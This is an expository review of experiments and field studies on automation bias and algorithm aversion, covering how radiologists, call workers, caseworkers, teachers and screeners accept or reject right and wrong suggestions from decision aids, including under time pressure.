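The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in 2010 that most automation bias occurs because operators pay too little attention to the underlying evidence. In their account, how much attention they pay depends on characteristics of the person, the situation and the machine. Each correct output makes the operator trust the machine more and check it less. If nothing goes wrong, checking less seems justified, and the operator checks even less until a failure reverses the process.

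Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an operator had to find the fault and order the right repair. An aid proposed a diagnosis, which the operator could check by clicking on two to four readings. Each reading stayed visible for ten seconds, and the clicks let the computer record which readings each person had opened before deciding. The most complex faults also required the operator to try out an adjustment.

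In the first experiment, 42 engineering students used one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. Manzey and his co-authors warned the students with the aid that it was imperfect and that they should check its diagnoses. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without the aid identified the same fault correctly.

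Of the 18 students who missed the error, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, so a failure to check does not explain most of the misses. Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had before, because something did not fit, while those who missed it moved on at their usual pace.

The second experiment stopped as soon as each of 88 students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked them what they had seen. Eleven had accepted it:

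- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was in fact much lower.
- One had seen and remembered the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, but could not clearly explain why.

Manzey and colleagues call the middle pattern "looking-but-not-seeing". It adds a third behaviour to the two that Skitka counted as commission errors. People's memory of a decision is an imperfect guide to what they noticed at the time, and 11 people are very few. But when the pilots studied by Mosier and her colleagues described their decisions, they made a similar mistake and "remembered" expected cues that had not been there.

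An office cannot rely on a record of checks as proof of review. A log can show that an asylum registration officer opened the passport scan before accepting a suggested nationality, but not whether the officer compared the scan with the suggestion.

The saved-effort explanation also has some support. In the first experiment, the students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for simple faults but completed only 91.1% of the necessary steps for the most complex ones. Students whose aid also carried out the repair skipped the most steps on complex faults, usually the test adjustments.

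The prediction about long reliable use had less support. The second experiment varied how many correct diagnoses the aid gave before its final failure and whether it had also failed once at the start. The table shows how many of the 22 students in each group accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---:|---:|
| No earlier failure | 6 | 3 |
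| One earlier failure | 0 | 2 |

An earlier failure cut the share of students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis from 20.4% to 4.5%. A longer run of correct diagnoses had no significant effect. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, fewer accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. Students who saw an early failure regained their trust in the aid after about 20 correct diagnoses but kept checking almost everything.

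The longest of these sessions lasted about two hours, whereas call-handlers and doctors may use the same program for years. The most relevant field evidence that Sánchez reviews comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, which introduced a program that marks possible growths during colonoscopies. When working without the program, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The drop could reflect fading attention or skill, but it could also reflect a change in patients or season. The study did not measure how often doctors missed growths that the program had failed to mark.

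### When the habit is reasonable

Operators can accept wrong suggestions for different reasons that look the same in the record. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) therefore object to the terms "over-reliance" and "complacency" in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* The terms suggest carelessness, so designers respond with training and warnings even when the error has another cause. Alberdi and colleagues studied programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and found that readers could do worse with such a program even while saying they did not trust it.

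An alerting program that marks suspicious features may lead an expert to miss a cancer in three ways. The expert may search less carefully where there are no marks. The expert may treat the absence of a mark as evidence against cancer, although the designers intended the marks only as reminders to look. Or the expert may stop acting on moderately suspicious features unless the program marks them too.

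An operator can accept a wrong suggestion for any of these reasons without trusting the program blindly. In the invented example of 10,000 emergency calls, the probability of a kidnap falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940 when the program raises no alert. A call-handler who questions callers less closely when there is no alert is responding correctly to the program's record, but may still miss some of the ten kidnaps that the program did not flag.

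Becoming stricter can also be reasonable, because a screening service can recall only so many women for further tests. If the program's marks lead readers to recall more women, the readers may compensate by recalling fewer whose images have no marks. The service may then find more cancers in total but miss some that the same readers would have found without the program.

In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without a program's marks. On the cancers that the program missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the marks and 39% with them. This shows that when a program fails to mark a cancer, specialists can miss it more often than they would unaided, even though the evidence is in the image. The study was small and deliberately included many program errors, so it cannot show how often this happens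 in practice.

The right remedy depends on which of these causes is responsible. Alberdi and colleagues give the example of requiring readers to record a provisional decision before seeing the marks. This might keep readers from searching less, but it could fail if the main problem is that they have become stricter about unmarked cases. It also adds work, which can make the search less thorough. Making the program more sensitive can also backfire, because it usually produces more false marks for readers to examine and dismiss.

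### Wrong advice to radiologists

Alert programs mostly cause omission errors, whereas a suggested category can directly cause commission errors. Dratsch and colleagues showed this in an experiment with 27 radiologists, who each gave 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. The experimenters made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

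| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups scored within three percentage points of one another when the suggestions were right. The most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced when the suggestions were wrong. An office that tested its staff only on cases the machine got right could easily conclude that beginners with the tool were as good as experts.

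The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the drop from one column to the other reflects both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones. For example, if the inexperienced group would have rated 60% of the images correctly without suggestions, right suggestions would have added about 20 percentage points and wrong ones would have removed about 40.

The experiment also used no real AI, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. In the main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, far more than Sánchez would expect from a system in clinical use. This planted error rate has a large effect on overall accuracy, which works out from the table to 61.7% for inexperienced and 71.3% for very experienced radiologists. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists reacted to them in the same way, overall accuracy would be 76.7% and 80.5%.

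They might react differently, however, because they would have fewer chances to become suspicious. The experiment gives good evidence that specialists can follow wrong advice, but little basis for estimating how many errors this causes in a clinic.

### Radiographers who had already answered

The losses were much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for injuries or disease in X-rays of the arm and hand. They first answered alone, then saw a coloured map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally its yes-or-no verdict with a confidence percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

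Participants' accuracy rose from 49.2% to 62.6% on the examinations where the AI was right and fell from 62.3% to 57.5% where it was wrong. Across all examinations, accuracy rose by about 5.6 points, even though the AI was not much better than a coin toss. Accuracy could rise because the participants were no better than the AI on their own, and because most of them kept their correct answers when the AI disagreed.

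Students were easier to mislead than qualified radiographers. Their accuracy fell by 9.6 points where the AI was wrong, compared with 4.3 for the radiographers. They also reported changing their minds after 32.7% of the verdicts, compared with 19.3% for the radiographers. Both groups gained a similar amount where the AI was right, so the students' greater willingness to change their answers harmed them more without helping them more.

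These figures are rough, because each participant saw only three examinations and 43% used a mobile phone, on which X-rays are hard to read. Participants also had reasons to resist the AI that the radiologists lacked. They had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and they seem to have noticed its faults, since their average trust in it fell by 0.7 points on a 0-to-5 scale during the study.

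### Training and distrust

Training in AI does not seem to be enough to stop operators from accepting wrong suggestions. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the suggestions for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others.

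The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without removing it. A language model also gives reasons in fluent prose, and a physician may accept part of the argument while rejecting the conclusion, so the trial was not a simple test of whether people accept a wrong label. Sánchez suggests that checking such an answer takes about the same reasoning as making the diagnosis alone, whereas a doctor can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, but it agrees with the saved-effort account.

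Lower trust in a wrong suggestion is not enough to stop people from accepting it either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower, after adjustment for other factors. But they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations, along with about 84% of the correct ones.

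The participants were therefore sensitive to the quality of the recommendations, but slightly doubting a recommendation did not give them a better answer. The averages cannot show that the same person doubted a recommendation and then accepted it, because some participants may have distrusted and rejected the wrong advice while others trusted and accepted it.

After each case, the participants learned whether the recommendation had been right, and won or lost points. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation, which came after four correct ones, and the average acceptance rate across all the wrong recommendations was 50%. The cases differed in difficulty, so this does not prove that feedback was useless. In the capsule experiment, by contrast, a single failure was nearly enough to make people careful. A likely reason for the difference is that the engineering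 students could check a diagnosis against instruments that settled the question, while the nurses had only a short description of a patient and their own knowledge, so being on guard helped them less.

There are good reasons not to treat 50% as a typical rate for nurses. The participants came from a paid online panel that did not verify their licences, and diagnosing a patient from a paragraph is not most nurses' normal work. They also had to accept or reject each recommendation as a whole, whereas in a clinic they could have accepted part of it, waited or asked a colleague.

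### What experience changes

Wrong suggestions did less harm when radiologists and radiographers were more experienced. In the nurse study, trust differed more between correct and wrong recommendations among participants with more than ten years' experience, but this result was exploratory and didn't measure which recommendations they accepted. Experienced people are more likely to have a firm answer of their own, so they can notice when a suggestion conflicts with it.

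That protection may not extend to omission errors. In a study by Mosier's group, experienced pilots were more likely to make them. Years of work with reliable equipment can teach people what a case should look like, but also that they rarely need to look when no warning appears. An office should not assume that its senior staff will catch whatever the program fails to flag, even if they are good at rejecting its wrong suggestions.

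### Experts doing their own work

A more basic objection is that many experiments have tested people unlike real operators. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine hired online workers for tasks in which they had no knowledge or stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so accepting the computer's answer may be sensible. Another two of the nine tested people with relevant expertise, but on a task they did not do at work.

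Ziadeh and Knoche found much weaker evidence of bias in studies where experts did realistic versions of their own work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. They suggest that much of the reported bias may come from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly.

The pattern is a good reason not to apply the acceptance rates of online workers to call-handlers or doctors. But it comes from about a dozen studies, sorted by whether they found bias, not by how large the bias was. A small study of specialists can easily miss an effect that a large online study would detect. The tasks also differed. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most of the studies that found bias asked participants to predict future events, and such predictions are harder for anyone to check.

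A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference in the 2,784-person experiment on emissions figures, so lack of incentive is also not a full explanation. Several groups of specialists have followed wrong advice on tasks close to their own work, among them the radiologists rating mammograms, the readers in the eye-tracking study and the reviewers of classified documents at Sandia. Manzey and colleagues also cite a study in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots advice about ice on the aircraft. Correct advice improved the pilots' decisions, but they did worse with wrong advice than with none, even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice.

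How much automation bias harms experts depends heavily on how often the machine is wrong. According to BrainFacts, 40 clinicians in a 2023 study looked for torn knee ligaments in MRI scans, and their accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, which would be fewer than 2 in every 100 readings. Even so, the AI prevented several times as many errors as it caused.

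## Why operators reject suggestions, right and wrong ones

Operators also override machines, as Copenhagen's dispatchers did when they ignored many cardiac arrest alerts. An office can't judge whether this helps unless it knows which suggestions its operators reject.

Suppose a program proposes one of two categories for each of 1,000 cases and is right in 800 of them. The table gives an invented example of how operators might respond.

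| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operator accepts | 720 correct entries | 100 wrong entries (over-reliance) |
| Operator rejects | 80 wrong entries (under-reliance) | 100 correct entries |

Accepting every suggestion would produce 200 errors. These operators make 180, because their overrides correct 100 entries and introduce errors in 80 others. If they had rejected the same number of suggestions at random, they would have rejected about 144 right ones and 36 wrong ones, and made about 308 errors.

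Overrides reduce errors only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. When a machine is right more than half the time, right suggestions outnumber wrong ones, so operators must reject wrong suggestions at a higher rate than right ones. At 80% accuracy, the rate must be more than four times as high, and at 95% accuracy, more than 19 times. With more than two categories, the ratio must be higher still, because an operator may replace one wrong code with another.

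### A hotline with faulty scores

Researchers studying live work rarely know which of a machine's outputs were wrong. A software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) find out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

Call workers at the hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. One model estimates the probability that the child will enter care outside the home, and another estimates the probability of a further report. The program converts both estimates to that scale and displays the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's score for out-of-home care is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

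The fault caused some database queries to wrongly return zero, so the program worked from an incomplete history of the family. De-Arteaga and her co-authors could later compare each displayed score with the one the model should have produced. Most pairs were equal or close, but some were far apart. The analysis covered 11,802 reports where a score was displayed and the decision was left to the worker.

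The workers took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. Among cases that the correct score would have labelled mandatory, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards, while the overall share stayed at about 45%. Where the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if that score was too low, and about 30% of the others. For cases that should have had the mandatory label, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score the workers saw, even when the displayed score for out-of-home care was more than 12 points too low.

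The operators were less successful with scores that were too high. They were less likely to investigate overestimated cases only in the highest group of scores. They investigated 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

The correct score is only a model's estimate, so a decision that agrees with it is not necessarily right. The results of the investigations are better evidence. Among the families it investigated with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The workers had therefore picked out families who seemed to need more help. The reports they closed without a visit cannot be checked in this way.

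Besides the score, the workers had the caller's account and could open the county's records, which held the correct history even when the program had misread it. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The screen showed neither the reasons for the score nor its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

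The workers could have made much the same decisions without noticing that a score was wrong, by forming a view from the call and the records and giving the score only modest weight. The study is therefore good evidence that independent information protects operators from a machine's mistakes, but weaker evidence that people can recognise a wrong score. Operators who see only a program's summary of a case would lack that protection.

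*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a follow-up on the same hotline, found no evidence that more experienced workers were better at compensating for the faulty scores. According to its abstract, however, senior workers were far more likely to send a case for investigation at a given score. The evidence comes from one county, where the errors were often mild and workers had time to look at the records.

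### What caseworkers say about a score

Records of decisions do not show why someone departed from a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, to look for the reasons. In these meetings, teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. They typically spent about 12 minutes on a report, going through the family's history and the new allegation before deciding whether to investigate. The county gave randomly selected teams a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from the home within two years. These teams were instructed to look at the score only after reaching an initial view.

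If the score supported the team's view, the team acknowledged it and moved on. The researchers found no case of anyone questioning a score that matched the team's view. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in between of little use. One team, unsure whether to investigate, looked up the score and saw an 8, which did not help it decide. A caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number".

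Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those with a score of 20 had a 35% chance, so the middle of this scale did not mean even odds. The screen displayed these percentages, but the caseworkers discussed only the scores. They therefore underestimated how informative a score of 8 was about removal, though a child who is unlikely to be removed may still need a visit.

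When the score contradicted the team's judgment, caseworkers usually explained why they thought the score was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to a family's past. One team, for example, closed a report that scored 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier problems. Caseworkers also suspected that the score was too sensitive to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking. Other objections concerned circumstances the program could not take into account, such as a social worker already helping the family or the allegation coming from a parent in the middle of a divorce.

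Some of these objections were sound, because the program used nothing from the new report and so lacked important evidence that the caseworkers had. Others were guesses. Caseworkers assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, but the program did not use those records. They also looked for faults only in scores that disagreed with their own judgment. This is a poor way to tell wrong scores from right ones, because a team that has misjudged a case can explain away a correct score as easily as a wrong one.

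The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of the score, and in both cases the score was high. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker went back to the child's cuts, which might have been scratches, though nobody had been able to rule out injuries. In the other, a team alerted the colleagues already handling an earlier report about the same child because the score was 20.

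Across the reports, the score had no significant association with the teams' decisions. Eiermann and colleagues take this as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. The result is a little odd, because even a team that never saw the score would tend to investigate the cases it rated as risky if both were judging the same thing. They may have been judging different things, since the teams had to decide whether a new allegation justified a visit, while the program predicted removal over the next two years. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a rough doubling of the odds of an investigation with a ten-point increase in the score.

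The transcripts do not record what later happened to the children, so they cannot be used to judge which rejections were right. They also date from soon after the tool was introduced, when some caseworkers admitted they had not read the training materials.

Scores can influence decisions more than this. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who received a score alongside the case records arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The Douglas County teams had already reached a position through discussion when they saw the score, which may partly explain the difference, but the trial also involved different decisions in a different agency.

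### After a visible mistake

Operators may also reject a program's suggestions because they have seen it fail. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) uses its title term for choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, and tests whether people are more likely to do this after seeing the algorithm make mistakes.

In the first of five studies, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done on their course, using details such as test scores and work experience. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Another saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, along with the true results. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on their own forecasts for ten more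 students or on the model's.

Choosing the model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The effect appeared again in three other studies. In two of these, participants predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In the third, participants chose between the model and another person, so pride in their own forecasts cannot be the whole explanation.

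Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one study. In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen its forecasts and 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own, larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

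The finding concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) observe in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers have cited the finding as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. In the original study, participants who had not seen the model's forecasts had more confidence in the model than in the human forecaster.

In an office, though, that first impression is unlikely to last. If its errors are independent, a program that is right 90% of the time has an 88% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 20 cases, so most operators who learn the correct answers will soon see it make one.

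Seeing a machine fail can also help operators, as it did in the space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, where students who doubted the machine could check each diagnosis and reject only the wrong ones. In the first forecasting study, participants had to accept or refuse the model's forecasts for all ten students at once and could not check any in advance, so those who distrusted the model had no option but to reject them all.

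De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on algorithm aversion has mostly used predictions about the future, which are always uncertain, whereas research on automation bias has mostly used tasks with an answer that people could in principle find. Coding an occupation is a task with such an answer, while a child-welfare risk score is a prediction, so aversion after an error may be a greater danger with risk scores.

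People are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly, according to three later studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016).

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Whether people follow advice can also depend on who the case is about. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call it *selective adherence* when people follow advice that matches a stereotype and disregard advice that does not. Their participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert.

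In their second study, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert, so the algorithm's advice neither created the prejudice nor removed it.

The third study, with civil servants, did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of an algorithm had led to discrimination. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the problem. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal.

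Selective adherence can shift errors from one group of people to another without changing an office's total number of overrides. De-Arteaga and her co-authors looked for this in Allegheny County. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, investigations became more common for both Black and White children after the county introduced the tool, with a slightly larger increase for White children. The follow-up study found racial differences in investigation rates at most values of the score, but attributed them to other factors, including differences in how much the software fault had affected the scores.

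### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared cadets with civilians and also tested whether people treat advice from an AI differently from the same advice from a person. They gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point the same task that 702 civilians from nine countries had done in an earlier survey. The civilians had all attended university and were no older than 25.

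Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers labeled the adviser on screen as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomly varied whether the advice was right.

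The researchers analyzed errors only for AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see every feature they needed. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%. The totals appear to include rounds with right advice, where this error was impossible. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age and other differences.

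Kahn and her co-authors suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' advantage. But the cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, who barely did better than guessing. The adjustment for practice scores relies on only five rounds, so it may not remove this difference. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

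The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably far too high. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, about as many as expected if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If the advice was correct in about half of those rounds, the 229 supposed rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten.

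It seems more likely that the experiment counted cadets as rejecting the advice when they gave the right answer, heard the AI agree and kept their answer. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, this would account for about 200 of the 229. The experiment is therefore useful evidence of over-reliance but cannot support a conclusion about under-reliance.

Attributing the advice to an AI instead of a human made no significant difference to how often either group changed their answers. But the cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not. Kahn and colleagues see this difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It might be in real work, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

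### Grades that were too harsh or too generous

An AI label did matter in a larger experiment with teachers, but only for errors in one direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right. Some teachers saw four right answers, which made the fair grade 8 and the existing one too harsh, while the others saw one, which made the fair grade 2 and the existing one too generous. The experimenters randomly attributed the existing grade to a colleague or to an AI.

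They measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one:

| Existing grade | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too generous (fair grade 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers who saw the harsh grade ended up 0.30 points further from the fair grade when they thought the harsh one came from an AI. This figure is adjusted for teachers' characteristics, and the article's abstract reports it as a 22% increase. The AI label made no significant difference for the generous grade. The confidence interval for that result includes an effect as large as the one for the harsh grade, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on whether the grade was too harsh or too generous.

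The label had a modest effect compared with the errors that remained under either label. The existing grade was three points wrong, and the teachers had a list that made the fair grade easy to work out. Their grades were still well over a point away from the fair grade on average, even when the existing grade came from a colleague. No group graded the exercise without seeing an existing grade, so the experiment cannot show how much of this gap was due to the suggestion. Some teachers may have disagreed that the number of right answers should determine the grade.

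Goulas and his co-authors attribute the result to how able and responsible the grader seemed. In their account, a strict AI looks competent, so teachers let its grade stand. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the grader's ability and responsibility after choosing a grade and may have been justifying their choice. The article is also inconsistent, since it describes teachers as rating the AI less able than a human grader but the AI label as raising perceived ability when the grade was harsh.

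The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they are not evidence that people comfortable with technology will be better at catching its mistakes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts in which human errors had made some recommended sentences too long and others too short. Judges tended to discount the recommendations that were too long, but were more willing to follow those that were too short for violent offences.

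## What time pressure changes

Whether an operator accepts or rejects a suggestion may also depend on how long they have to decide. Under a tight deadline, people might rely on the machine more, because accepting a suggestion is quicker than working out an answer. Alternatively, they might benefit less from its advice, because they have less time to read it and compare it with the evidence.

### Reasons to expect either

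If automation bias comes from saving effort, operators should rely on the machine more under a deadline, because checking its answer leaves less time for the rest of the case. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) adds that people under stress have less mental capacity to spare and tend to decide by intuition, including when they decide whether to rely on a machine.

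Advice takes time to absorb. An operator who has five seconds to examine an image and spends one of them on the advice loses a fifth of the viewing time. If the advice contradicts what they saw, deciding which is right takes even longer, and they may keep their first impression instead.

Which effect is stronger should depend on the task. An operator who sees the advice before looking at the case may skip their own search, whereas one who has already looked only has to choose between their own answer and the machine's. The time needed to check the advice also matters. In ten seconds, an operator can glance at a date of birth but can't open a family's case history, so when the check requires that history, they have to either trust the suggestion or ignore it.

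Relying more on an aid under time pressure is not necessarily worse. Suppose a person is right in 90% of cases with plenty of time and 80% when hurried, while the aid is right in 85% either way. If the person had to rely entirely on their own judgment or the aid's, they should use the aid only when hurried.

### Baggage X-rays against the clock

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey (2022) tested these ideas in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Time Pressure*. In two laboratory experiments, participants inspected X-ray images of luggage and had either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. The aid gave its advice before the participants' own inspection in one experiment and after it in the other.

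When the advice came first, the shorter time limit worsened performance whether or not people had an aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit harmed only people working alone, and even the less reliable aid offset its effect. A likely reason is that participants could spend all of their short inspection time inspecting, and then had a second chance to catch what they had missed. Haste did not improve overall performance in either experiment, though it could have if it had led people to follow an aid that was better than they were.

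In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to find a gun or knife in each image of a bag. The full image appeared for a fifth of a second and then went grey. Participants then moved a small window over it with the mouse to see what was underneath, which let the computer record how much of each bag they had searched.

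For half of the images, participants first saw a red or green signal from an aid that was right 85% of the time. In each block of 60 images, 30 of which contained a weapon, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon. Participants knew it could make both kinds of mistake.

Accuracy was 90.4% with the longer time limit and 83.7% with the shorter one. Most of the loss came from missed weapons, which rose by 9.4 percentage points, while false alarms rose by 4.0. The experiment counted no answer as "no threat", so some of these misses may have come from people who were still searching when time ran out.

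The hurried participants moved the window about 30% faster, but they still stopped searching sooner on bags without a weapon. These bags need the longest search, because a person can stop after finding a knife but otherwise has to look everywhere. Participants also stopped sooner on these bags when they had the aid, so both time pressure and the aid shortened the search needed to justify reporting no weapon.

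Time pressure also made people rely more on their expectations. The weapon was in the same quarter of the picture in 70% of the images that had one. Hurried participants were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter, while those with more time did equally well wherever it was. A hurried call-handler might similarly ask only the questions that identify the most common kinds of call, and so miss an unusual one.

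Rieger and colleagues found no sign that the hurried group depended more on the aid. They suggest this was sensible, since the aid was only moderately reliable and the participants were, on average, slightly more accurate without it. That is a good explanation for the group with 10 seconds, who were more accurate than the aid. It is less convincing for the group with 5 seconds, who found about 85% of the weapons, while the aid alone found 97%. Following the aid would have raised false alarms from roughly 17% to about 27% of harmless bags, but at an airport a false alarm is usually less serious than a missed weapon.

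### Why the pair did worse than the aid

In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2024), participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image, moving the mouse to see parts of it. Time pressure made people working alone worse at telling images with a target from images without one, but it did not have this effect on people with a highly reliable aid. The measure of this ability allowed for how readily each person reports a target.

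Participants searched less when they were hurried and when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey take this as a sign that people followed the advice without checking it thoroughly. The advice, or at least the expectation of it, also seems to have influenced people while they were still searching, so the 2022 finding that advice must come after the operator's own inspection may not apply to every task.

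People with the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone, however much time they had. The 2022 experiments mostly had the same result. This is consistent with people following the aid unchecked, because even a few needless overrides noticeably worsen results when an aid is very accurate.

*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes a common explanation, that people adjust to the advice in the right direction but not far enough. Suppose half of all bags contain a weapon, and an aid correctly classifies 95% of the bags with weapons and 95% of those without. When the aid signals a threat, the odds that the bag contains a weapon are 19 to 1. The screener should then declare the bag safe only if their own inspection provides even stronger evidence that it is safe. A screener who acts as if the odds were 4 to 1 will clear many bags that the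 aid correctly flagged. Time pressure could help such a screener by leaving less time to second-guess the aid, but in these experiments it did not make the screener and aid together perform as well as the aid alone.

### When haste improved the result

Earlier American experiments had found that improvement. In a simulated search for targets from an uncrewed aircraft, Rice, Keller and colleagues varied the time available and the reliability of the aid (*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, 2009). Hurried participants depended more on the aid, which improved overall results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

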